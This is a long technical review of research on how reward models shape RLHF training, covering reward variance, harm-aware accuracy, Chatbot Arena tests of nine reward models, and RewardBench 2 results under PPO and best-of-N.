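The variance can be arbitrarily low at any level of accuracy, because a reward model's scores can be squeezed into a very narrow range without changing their order. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, for any starting policy and any length of time, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes longer. They also construct a reward model that gives one good answer a high score and misranks nearly every pair that doesn't include it. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%, yet training time is roughly inversely proportional to the good answer's starting probability.

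These constructions are extreme, and the proof about the inaccurate reward model covers only the simplified policy. A language model has so many possible answers that any particular long one may start with a tiny probability, so even the "fast" time could be enormous unless learning carries over between similar answers. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that inaccuracy is better.

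### Six reward models for one Pythia policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on example answers and used it as the starting policy. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward. They then trained five reward models on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts with answers from the policy. Answers to the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

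The sixth reward model is artificial. It gives the same scores as the gold reward on half of the training prompts and a thousandth of those scores on the other half, so it still ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly, but the average variance of its scores is lower.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
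| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To make the variances comparable, the team sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts for each reward model and divided the model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. The total variance is then one, and the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help a policy choose between answers. The gold reward is itself fairly flat by this measure, with a variance of about a quarter.

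The team then trained the policy with RLOO and measured how much the gold reward rose after one epoch, which in their software covers half the training prompts. Across the six reward models, this gain had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy, where accuracy was measured on both kinds of answer. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly.

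The main correlations depend heavily on the artificial model. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance and by on-policy accuracy, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. Only the artificial model separates the two, because it has the lowest variance and the highest accuracy. It also resembles a good reward model that is switched off on half the prompts more than one that is flat on all of them. If the two halves are alike, its variance on the untouched half is about 0.22, close to the gold reward's 0.256.

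Even so, the artificial model was not the worst of the six. The published rank correlations fit only one order of gains after the first epoch: the reward model with 50% on-policy pairs came first, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the artificial model, and last the one with no on-policy pairs. That last model had nearly three times the artificial model's variance but only 58.7% on-policy accuracy.

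The team repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and the gain in gold reward.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
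| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, scores normalized differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

With six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Variance alone reaches that only with Pythia-2.8B. The combined measure, a simple average of two different quantities, has the highest correlation in all five experiments but no particular theoretical basis. Its lead is very small in the third experiment, where no measure predicted the gain well. Apart from the artificial one, the reward models in that experiment had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance could do little to distinguish them.

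Variance predicted the increase in the reward used for training much better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This is consistent with the theory, since variance affects how fast a policy can raise its score, while accuracy affects how much of that increase reflects real improvement.

A learned reward model can speed up early progress, but when training continued for long enough, the gold reward levelled off earlier than under direct training and sometimes fell. With more accurate reward models, the policy usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point. A perfectly accurate model could therefore do better than a less accurate one at equal KL divergence but worse after equal training time.

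### Is the problem only speed and scale?

Teams often stop training after a few epochs because training for longer is expensive and risks overoptimization. An accurate reward model that trains the policy slowly may therefore give a worse policy by that point, even if it could catch up with more training. Low reward variance might then help to explain results like those of Chen and colleagues (2024), in which moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. However, the best reward model's rewards were more spread out in only two of the three tasks.

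Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling the rewards didn't change the pattern. They point out that when the true gradient is small, an estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. They also used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its step size to the recent size of the gradients, so a larger scale mostly weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards.

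Multiplying every score by the same number can't fix a reward model that is flat on some prompts and steep on others. GRPO comes closer, because it rescales the scores for each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers and computes each advantage as follows, in the notation of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Consider a group of ten answers about rice: five of "a few days", four of "three to four days" and one of the best answer. Before rescaling, the best answer has an advantage of 0.014 under A and 0.76 under B, a 54-fold difference. After rescaling, the advantages are 2.1 and 2.9. Most of A's disadvantage has disappeared, so this objection to the theory's practical importance is a serious one.

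But rescaling doesn't help when every answer in a group gets the same score. Standard GRPO implementations then set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the group contributes nothing to the update. This often happens with rewards that are either zero or one, when all the sampled answers are correct or all are wrong.

When the scores differ only slightly, rescaling gives a gap of 0.01 as much weight as a gap of 1. This is harmless for A, whose small gaps are all correct. But a real reward model's small gaps may be mostly error, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* objects that GRPO doesn't account for how reliable the scores are. GRPO can therefore push the policy towards answers that the reward model happened to overrate.

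Ge and Liang (2026) prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards can speed up training, by an amount that depends on the average spread of rewards within prompts. The division in effect adapts the step size to each prompt. In their mathematics experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, the different ways of normalizing gave statistically indistinguishable results.

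Razin and colleagues ran GRPO, but only with four public reward models. They again found that different reward models worked best for different policies. They didn't report a GRPO run with the artificial low-variance model, which would have tested the objection directly. Variance was a poor guide to the results they reported. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four for every policy, but produced the largest gain in gold reward for two of the three. One of those two leads was within the variation between runs.

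### The best reward model depends on the starting policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose two policies have the same average gold reward. One often writes a good short answer and almost never a good detailed one, and the other does the reverse. A reward model that gives a high score only to the good short answer will train the first policy quickly, but the second may take arbitrarily long. A reward model that gives a high score only to the good detailed answer has the opposite effect. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this, again for the simplified policy, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

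They tested the idea by training several policies with the same four public reward models. The table shows the average gain in gold reward over three RLOO runs.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
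| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Of the four reward models, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best choice for the version of Llama-3.2-1B that the team fine-tuned and, by a small margin, the worst for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Its reward variance was 0.600 for the team's version and 0.299 for Meta's. All four had much lower variance for Meta's version, probably because its answers were already more alike in quality.

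High reward variance alone does not ensure a large gain in gold reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies, and training against it raised its own score the most. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and little of the increase carried over to the gold reward.

The evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy is weaker for larger policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score, came first for each of three policies of about 3 billion parameters, though for one of them its lead was within the variation between runs. Malik and colleagues found another reason to choose a reward model to suit the policy, since reward models built from a different model family than the policy did worse under PPO than their benchmark scores suggested.

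### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance measures how spread out the scores are but doesn't identify which ones are wrong. Shang and colleagues classify errors by how they affect the gold reward during policy gradient training.

Some reward model errors are benign. If an answer's wrong score is below the policy's average, training pushes its probability down, and the exact score matters little. An exception is an error that gives the best answer a low score, because the policy then learns to avoid that answer. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes are also usually benign, as the formula for the push implies.

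For the guarantee about rare answers to hold over longer training, the proof requires the misjudged answers to be exponentially less probable. An error on an answer the policy writes once in a million times may be harmless for a few epochs but matter later, if the reward model's score is high enough for the answer to keep gaining probability.

The best-known harmful error a reward model can make is to score a bad answer above the best one, which leads the policy towards the bad answer. A less obvious error is to give a bad answer a middling score. The best answer still scores higher, but if the bad one is much more likely at the start of training, the policy can keep giving it for a long time.

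The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible answers. The best has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1 each. In the hardest version, the policy starts with a 5% probability of writing the best answer, 50% of writing the mediocre one and 15% of writing each of the others.

The average gold reward is then zero. The push on the best answer is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the push on the mediocre answer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as strong. Training pushes both answers up, but because probabilities must sum to one, the mediocre answer gains so much that the best answer's probability falls. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and both pushes are close to zero, so the policy shifts to the best answer only very slowly.

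Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average reward falls to −0.9, and only the best answer is above it. Its push is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and its probability rises from the first step. In the simulation, training on these wrong scores reached the best answer sooner than training on the gold reward, and the difference was larger when the best answer was rarer at the start.

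Choosing the reward with the higher variance at the start of training would have been a mistake here. The initial reward variance is 0.82 with the gold reward and 0.19 with the wrong scores, but with the gold reward it later falls to 0.0004, when the policy writes the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best answer 1% of the time. A team that measured variance only before training would miss this drop.

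Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long when the best answer is rare enough. If its starting probability is p, training on the gold reward takes a time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training on the wrong scores takes at most order 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows only as p^(−1/13), so the best answer would have to become about 8,000 times rarer for the ratio to double. The delay in a given case may be much longer than the guarantee, but the proof alone doesn't show that the effect is large in practice.

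It also assumes that learning about one answer affects the others only because probabilities must sum to one. In a language model, similar answers share parameters. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, raising its probability can also raise the best answer's, and some credit for the mediocre answer may even be necessary. If raising the probabilities of the two answers requires opposite changes to the parameters, the trap gets worse.

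One experiment tested partial credit on a real language model, using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, the policy could learn only that one from partial credit. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest, because it sometimes produced too few fully correct responses to learn from. With some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both from partial credit even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

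### Counting only the errors likely to do harm

A team usually doesn't know the gold reward, so it can't sort its reward model's errors exactly. But it can tell whether the reward model scores a rejected answer below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues use this to define harm-aware accuracy, which for pairs of answers is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x,y^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\}\,\right]$$

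Here r̄(x) is an estimate of the policy's average score on the prompt, from ten sampled answers. A pair now counts as correct if the reward model ranks it correctly or if the rejected answer scores below the average. Sampling and scoring these answers takes far less compute than a training run, and the same samples can be used for every reward model.

In the rice example, B gives its two misranked answers 0.2 and 0.1, both below the average of 0.239, so its harm-aware accuracy is 100%, up from 83%. That is reasonable, since the error doesn't stop B from promoting the best answer. But A also scores 100%, so the new measure still doesn't capture the 50-fold difference in their pushes.

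The team compared the two measures by training four policies with each of 13 public reward models, with three runs for each combination. ArmoRM again served as the gold reward. The table gives rank correlations with the gain in gold reward, and the selection regret as a percentage of the largest gain. Both can be calculated from the published results for each reward model.

| Starting policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware accuracy |
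|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama policies, picking the best of the 13 reward models for both. It made the choice worse for OLMo and changed nothing for Qwen. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction tuning, and its own answers seem to have scored so low that almost no rejected answer fell below their average, so the formula had almost no errors to excuse. No correlation reached 0.4 before rounding, and with 13 reward models, even 0.4 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

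The accuracies ran only from 77.8% to 86.4%, which probably explains some of this weakness. Each was measured on 500 prompts, so its margin of error is more than three percentage points. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether accuracy can be used to distinguish a poor reward model from a good one.

That range can hide large differences in how reward models affect a policy. With an accuracy of 82.8%, internlm2-1_8b-reward was the sixth most accurate of the 13. It produced the largest gain for OLMo, but it lowered the gold reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. It also made Qwen worse, although all the others improved it substantially. Such large drops suggest that these two policies learned to write answers that the reward model badly overrated. The test set could not reveal this because it contained other models'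 answers.

Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each test pair by how likely the policy was to write its answers, as the theory suggests. This didn't consistently help, so errors on unlikely answers are probably not the main reason that accuracy predicted so poorly.

The choice of prompts mattered more. When the team measured accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, still using ArmoRM to determine which answers were better, the correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold reward became negative. Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on those prompts would have lost between 24% and 28% of the best available gain for the Llama and OLMo policies, and 6% for Qwen. The results were similar with a different gold reward, with another training dataset and when a GPT model judged the policies' answers.

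## Nine reward models judged by Chatbot Arena voters

In most of the experiments so far, another model decided which policy was best. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) let the public decide. They trained nine policies with nine public reward models and entered the policies on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. They then used the votes to check Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), their new set of tests for reward models.

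### One recipe, nine sources of labels

Every policy started as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from earlier Arena conversations and the rest from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the mathematics test MATH. The starting model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred answer in a training pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn place in that reward model's ranking, and the draw was the same for every reward model. The team then used DPO to train one policy on each set of 8,000 pairs.

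The prompts, sampled answers and training settings were identical, so the policies differed mainly because the reward models ranked the answers differently. Only the order of the scores entered the training data, so tiny gaps between a reward model's scores did not put it at a disadvantage, although they can under policy gradient training.

From September 10 to 16, 2024, Arena users compared answers from the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which model had written which answer. They cast 12,190 votes, with about 2,000 involving each model. A Bradley-Terry fit converted the votes into Arena scores. A model that leads another by 38 points would be expected to win about 55% of comparisons between them.

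| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Accuracy on correctness | Policy's Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
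| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Both accuracy columns come from PPE. The human preference test has 16,038 Arena comparisons between answers from 20 chat models, and accuracy on it excludes ties. The correctness test pairs a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, using five benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

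### Which gaps are larger than the voting error

The policies' scores have intervals of about 9.5 points either way, so two policies need to be roughly 13 points apart before chance in the voting is an unlikely explanation for the gap. By that standard, four reward models clearly improved the policy, four left it no better than it started, and ArmoRM fell just short of a clear improvement, with a gain of 11 points. Athene-RM-70B's policy ranked first, but its lead could be due to chance because the next two policies are within 12 points of it.

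The size of the reward model did not predict the policy's score well. Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest, produced the lowest-scoring policy, although that policy was only six points from the starting model, well within the error. The best policy closed three quarters of the gap between the starting model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from voting. The team trained one policy per reward model, so a second training run might have moved some scores outside their intervals.

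Of the two InternLM2 reward models, the 20-billion-parameter version scored higher on correctness, 63% against 60%, but the policy trained with it scored lower than the smaller version's, 1173 against 1204. Voting error can't plausibly explain the 31-point gap, so a test can mislead about which reward model will produce the better policy.

The larger model's advantage on correctness came entirely from one benchmark, a test of short Python programs called MBPP-Plus. It picked the working program 58% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did worse than guessing, at 44%. On the other four benchmarks, the smaller model was half a point ahead on average. Accuracy on human preferences put the two in the right order, 62.05% against 61.00%, but did not indicate the size of the gap. A straight line through the nine results rises about four Arena points per percentage point of accuracy,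 so it would predict a lead of four points.

### What predicted the votes

Accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure in PPE. Frick and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.77. The published figures give a correlation of 0.71 for accuracy over the whole preference set and 0.60 for average accuracy on the five correctness benchmarks. The best of those five, the mathematics benchmark, gives 0.75 by itself.

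PPE also tested whether each reward model could rank the 20 chat models in the same order as the voters did. Scores on this test had almost no relation to how good the trained policies were. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the highest rank correlation with the voters' order, at 0.95, but it matched the fewest individual votes and the policy trained with it was no better than the starting model. OffsetBias-8B had the lowest correlation, at 0.69, yet its policy clearly improved.

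Averaging probably explains this. Each chat model appears in about 1,600 of the comparisons, so a reward model can misjudge many single pairs and still rank the models' averages correctly. Making the training pairs here instead required telling apart 16 answers from one model. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy may suit reward models meant for training, and rank correlation those meant for ranking models.

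A reward model's weak areas seemed to matter more than its strong ones. Frick and colleagues split the preference set into six overlapping categories, including hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and put the scores in each on a common scale. They then summarized each reward model by its best category, its worst or something in between. For nearly every metric, summaries closer to the worst category better predicted the quality of the trained model, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

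That explanation is reasonable for reinforcement learning but fits this experiment less well, because DPO trained these policies on a fixed set of answers. Nine policies are also far too few to establish an improvement from 0.77 to 0.80.

### How much nine policies can show

If the nine results were independent, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the true relation could be nearly perfect or too weak to be useful. The interval is also not adjusted for the team having tried 12 metrics across 12 domains. A useless metric would reach 0.77 by chance a little under 1% of the time, but the best of 20 independent useless metrics would do so about 14% of the time. In accuracy's favor, most researchers would have chosen it in advance, and it did well across the categories.

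The nine reward models are also not independent of one another. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained both Skywork models on about 82,000 pairs, and ArmoRM, another of the nine, labeled 73% of those pairs. The two Athene models share a developer, as do the two InternLM2 models.

Without the two Athene models, the correlation between accuracy on human preferences and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Some drop is expected, because removing the two highest scorers narrows the range of scores. But a team choosing among the other seven by accuracy on human preferences would have picked Skywork-Llama-8B, whose policy was no better than the starting model and 28 points below the best of the seven. Choosing by correctness would have led to OffsetBias-8B, whose policy was four points below the best.

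Four of PPE's researchers had also helped develop Athene. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, notes this connection and says it is unclear whether Athene's training data resembled the test. If it did, the Athene models may have both matched the test votes and pleased the later voters because they had learned Arena users' preferences, which other reward models had not.

The experiment also favors the human preference test because the test comparisons, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. This helps a company whose users resemble Arena's, since the test measures the preferences its policy has to satisfy. But a company building a medical or legal assistant can't assume that the same test would predict its results equally well.

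### Why high RewardBench scores went with worse policies

Among these nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score. ArmoRM, Nemotron-4-340B and Skywork-Gemma-27B had each held first place on the RewardBench leaderboard, but none produced a policy that was clearly better than the starting model. A team that chose Skywork-Gemma-27B because it was still first in October 2024 would have had a selection regret of 43 Arena points.

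Ai2's announcement of *RewardBench* listed the link between test scores and trained policies as future work. By late 2024, several flaws were making the scores harder to interpret. The right and wrong math solutions differed in length and, as Zhilin Wang notes, in how they presented their final answers. GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answer in parts of the difficult chat category, which helped reward models trained on its labels.

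Some reward models had also seen the test prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's next release dropped 4,957 training pairs, about 6% of the total, because they overlapped with RewardBench. The cleaned version still ranked at or near the top of the leaderboard, so the overlap was probably not the main reason for the high scores.

The team picked nine reward models that did well on RewardBench, expecting them to be the hardest to tell apart. The narrow range of scores weakens the correlation, and with only nine policies its sign could easily be due to chance. The result is a good reason not to choose among leading reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it is only weak evidence about whether the benchmark can reject bad ones.

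*RM-Bench* (2024), a better-designed test that pits plain correct answers against polished wrong ones, also failed to predict which of these models would produce the best policy. It covers at least five of the nine, with averages from 67.1% to about 70%. InternLM2-7B had the lowest average of the five, below the larger InternLM2 model, but produced the best policy. Nemotron-4-340B had the second highest and produced the worst. Zhilin Wang recommended RM-Bench for general use in June 2025.

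### Voters' taste for length and formatting

Arena voters tend to like long answers. Always choosing the longer answer matches 59.8% of the votes in the preference set, more than Nemotron-4-340B, OffsetBias-8B or Skywork-Gemma-27B matched. Length influenced Nemotron-4-340B unusually little. When voters preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with them 63% of the time, more often than any other reward model or AI judge in the comparison. InternLM2-7B agreed only 46% of the time.

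This suggests that length may explain the results. Reward models that favor long answers may teach policies to write them, and voters may then prefer those answers. Frick and colleagues tested this by recalculating the Arena scores to adjust for length and markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

| Policy trained with | Lead over the starting model | Lead after adjusting for style |
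|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 38 | 32 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 31 | 26 |
| InternLM2-7B | 26 | 24 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 22 | 20 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 11 | 8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | −6 | −7 |

Adjusting for style reduces the best policy's lead by about a sixth, leaves the gap between the two InternLM2 policies at 31 points, and hardly changes the order of the policies. LMArena found that the same kind of adjustment did change the ranking on its main leaderboard. The models there came from many developers with different habits, while these nine policies all began with the style of one Llama model.

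The adjustment slightly weakened the correlation between accuracy on human preferences and the Arena scores, and left the correlations for correctness unchanged. A test built from votes seems to predict the Arena scores slightly better because both reflect voters' taste in presentation. The adjustment can't remove preferences for qualities such as a confident or flattering tone, which are harder to count than words and bullet points.

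### A mild test of the reward models

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might require different qualities in a reward model, because it carries a greater risk of overoptimization than one round of DPO. In their experiment, each reward model chose among only 16 answers per prompt, all written by the starting model, and never scored what the policy wrote after training.

PPE's best-of-N results suggest that heavier optimization could have changed which of the two InternLM2 reward models ranked higher. When InternLM2-7B selected among answers from Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the share of correct selections peaked at 57% and fell to 46% with 32 samples. InternLM2-20B fell only from 59% to 57%. On answers from Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the starting model, the smaller reward model ended at 58% and the larger at 57%. InternLM2-7B's weakness therefore depended on which model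 wrote the answers, and it might have affected training if the policy had moved far enough from Llama's usual answers.

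## RewardBench 2 and later benchmarks checked against training results

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict how good a policy becomes when trained with PPO, whereas the Arena experiment used DPO. They also tried best-of-N with a much larger set of reward models. The reward models that worked best with PPO differed from those that worked best with best-of-N.

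### What RewardBench 2 asks

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What a correct answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoids false or invented claims |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a constraint that a program can check |
| Mathematics | 183 | reaches the right result |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as written guidelines require |
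| Focus | 495 | answers the question asked, not a similar one |
| Ties | 102 | is one of several equally valid answers |

In the first five domains, the reward model must pick one correct answer out of four, which is harder than ranking pairs. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pass between 70% and 90% of these items, depending on how often its errors fall on the same prompts. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, and the format probably explains part of that drop.

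A ties prompt might ask for a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among correct ones. Otherwise a policy could gain more by switching from "red" to "green" than by correcting a mistake.

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The team checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models and found no overlap, so shared questions can't explain a link between benchmark scores and later results. The final score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a focus prompt.

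### 113 reward models under best-of-N

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference training. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

The reward models' scores covered a wide range, which tends to raise a correlation. By the earlier formula for range restriction, the correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.40 among reward models whose scores spread a quarter as widely. The team also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing well made little difference, and results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. The correlation is therefore likely to be weaker for a laboratory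 with a strong policy and several good reward models.

### Seventeen PPO runs

For the second test, the team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how they relate to the policy and its training prompts. The best-of-16 averages come from a different set of tests, so they can't be compared with the PPO averages.

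| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | PPO policy | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu base, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu base, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

A team choosing by RewardBench 2 score would have picked the Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9. That model was the best of the 17 under best-of-16 sampling, but it raised the policy by only 0.4 points under PPO, a selection regret of 6.2.

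Whether the benchmark seems to work under PPO depends on which reward models one includes. The published results give these correlations with the RewardBench 2 score:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the three with flipped labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine with a matching base and prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The PPO correlation across all 17 reward models depends mostly on the worst one, which scored 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Without that model, the correlation is 0.21. So the benchmark can identify a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences, but its score was no help in ranking the other 16.

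Other benchmarks did no better. Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on RM-Bench, the first RewardBench and both parts of PPE, the benchmark from the Arena experiment. A Llama-based reward model came first on three of these four tests, and choosing it would have lowered the trained policy's score by 4.3 to 6.2 points. On PPE's human preference test, a Llama-based model tied with a Tulu-based one whose policy reached 59.5. These failures are not independent, because scores on all five benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 or higher.

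### Why the policies levelled off near 60

Among the nine well-matched reward models, a difference of 19 points on RewardBench 2 had no visible effect on the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark, and the lowest-scoring reward model led to a policy that scored 60.2. Much of the remaining variation between policies is probably due to chance. Two of the nine reward models had the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, two thirds of the range across all nine.

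The ceiling may come from this setup rather than from reward models in general. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. If these preferences can improve this policy by only about six points on these nine tests, any reward model that captures most of the preferences will produce a policy with about the same score.

The team's reporting method may also hide differences between reward models. It reported the best checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, from each reward model's runs, so a policy that reaches 60 and then collapses gets the same score as one that stays at 60. The plateau therefore applies to the best policy a team can find by testing checkpoints, and gives little information about how long training can safely continue.

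Some of the nine reward models made two or three passes through their training data, and these did as well as the others. That many passes therefore doesn't seem to cause the overfitting that Chen and colleagues suspected, although some of their reward models had made more than 20.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had already found a plateau with a larger policy, Tulu 2 13B. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of six datasets that included it. The starting policy averaged 56.8 across all their tests.

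| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain under best-of-N | Policy's grade-school mathematics score | Policy's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with by far the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest average score. Of the reward models trained only on UltraFeedback, the larger one nearly doubled the gain under best-of-N but added only 0.6 points under PPO. Ivison and colleagues conclude that better reward models had a large effect on mathematics and little on anything else. The mathematics result comes from only one of the four reward models, since the 70B model trained on the mixture did worse on mathematics than the smaller UltraFeedback model, despite the mixture's extra mathematics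 data.

Changing the preference data made a much larger difference. Among policies trained with PPO, the average score ranged from 55.9 with Chatbot Arena votes to 62.2 with UltraFeedback. Training on the Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4, which left the policy slightly worse overall than when it started.

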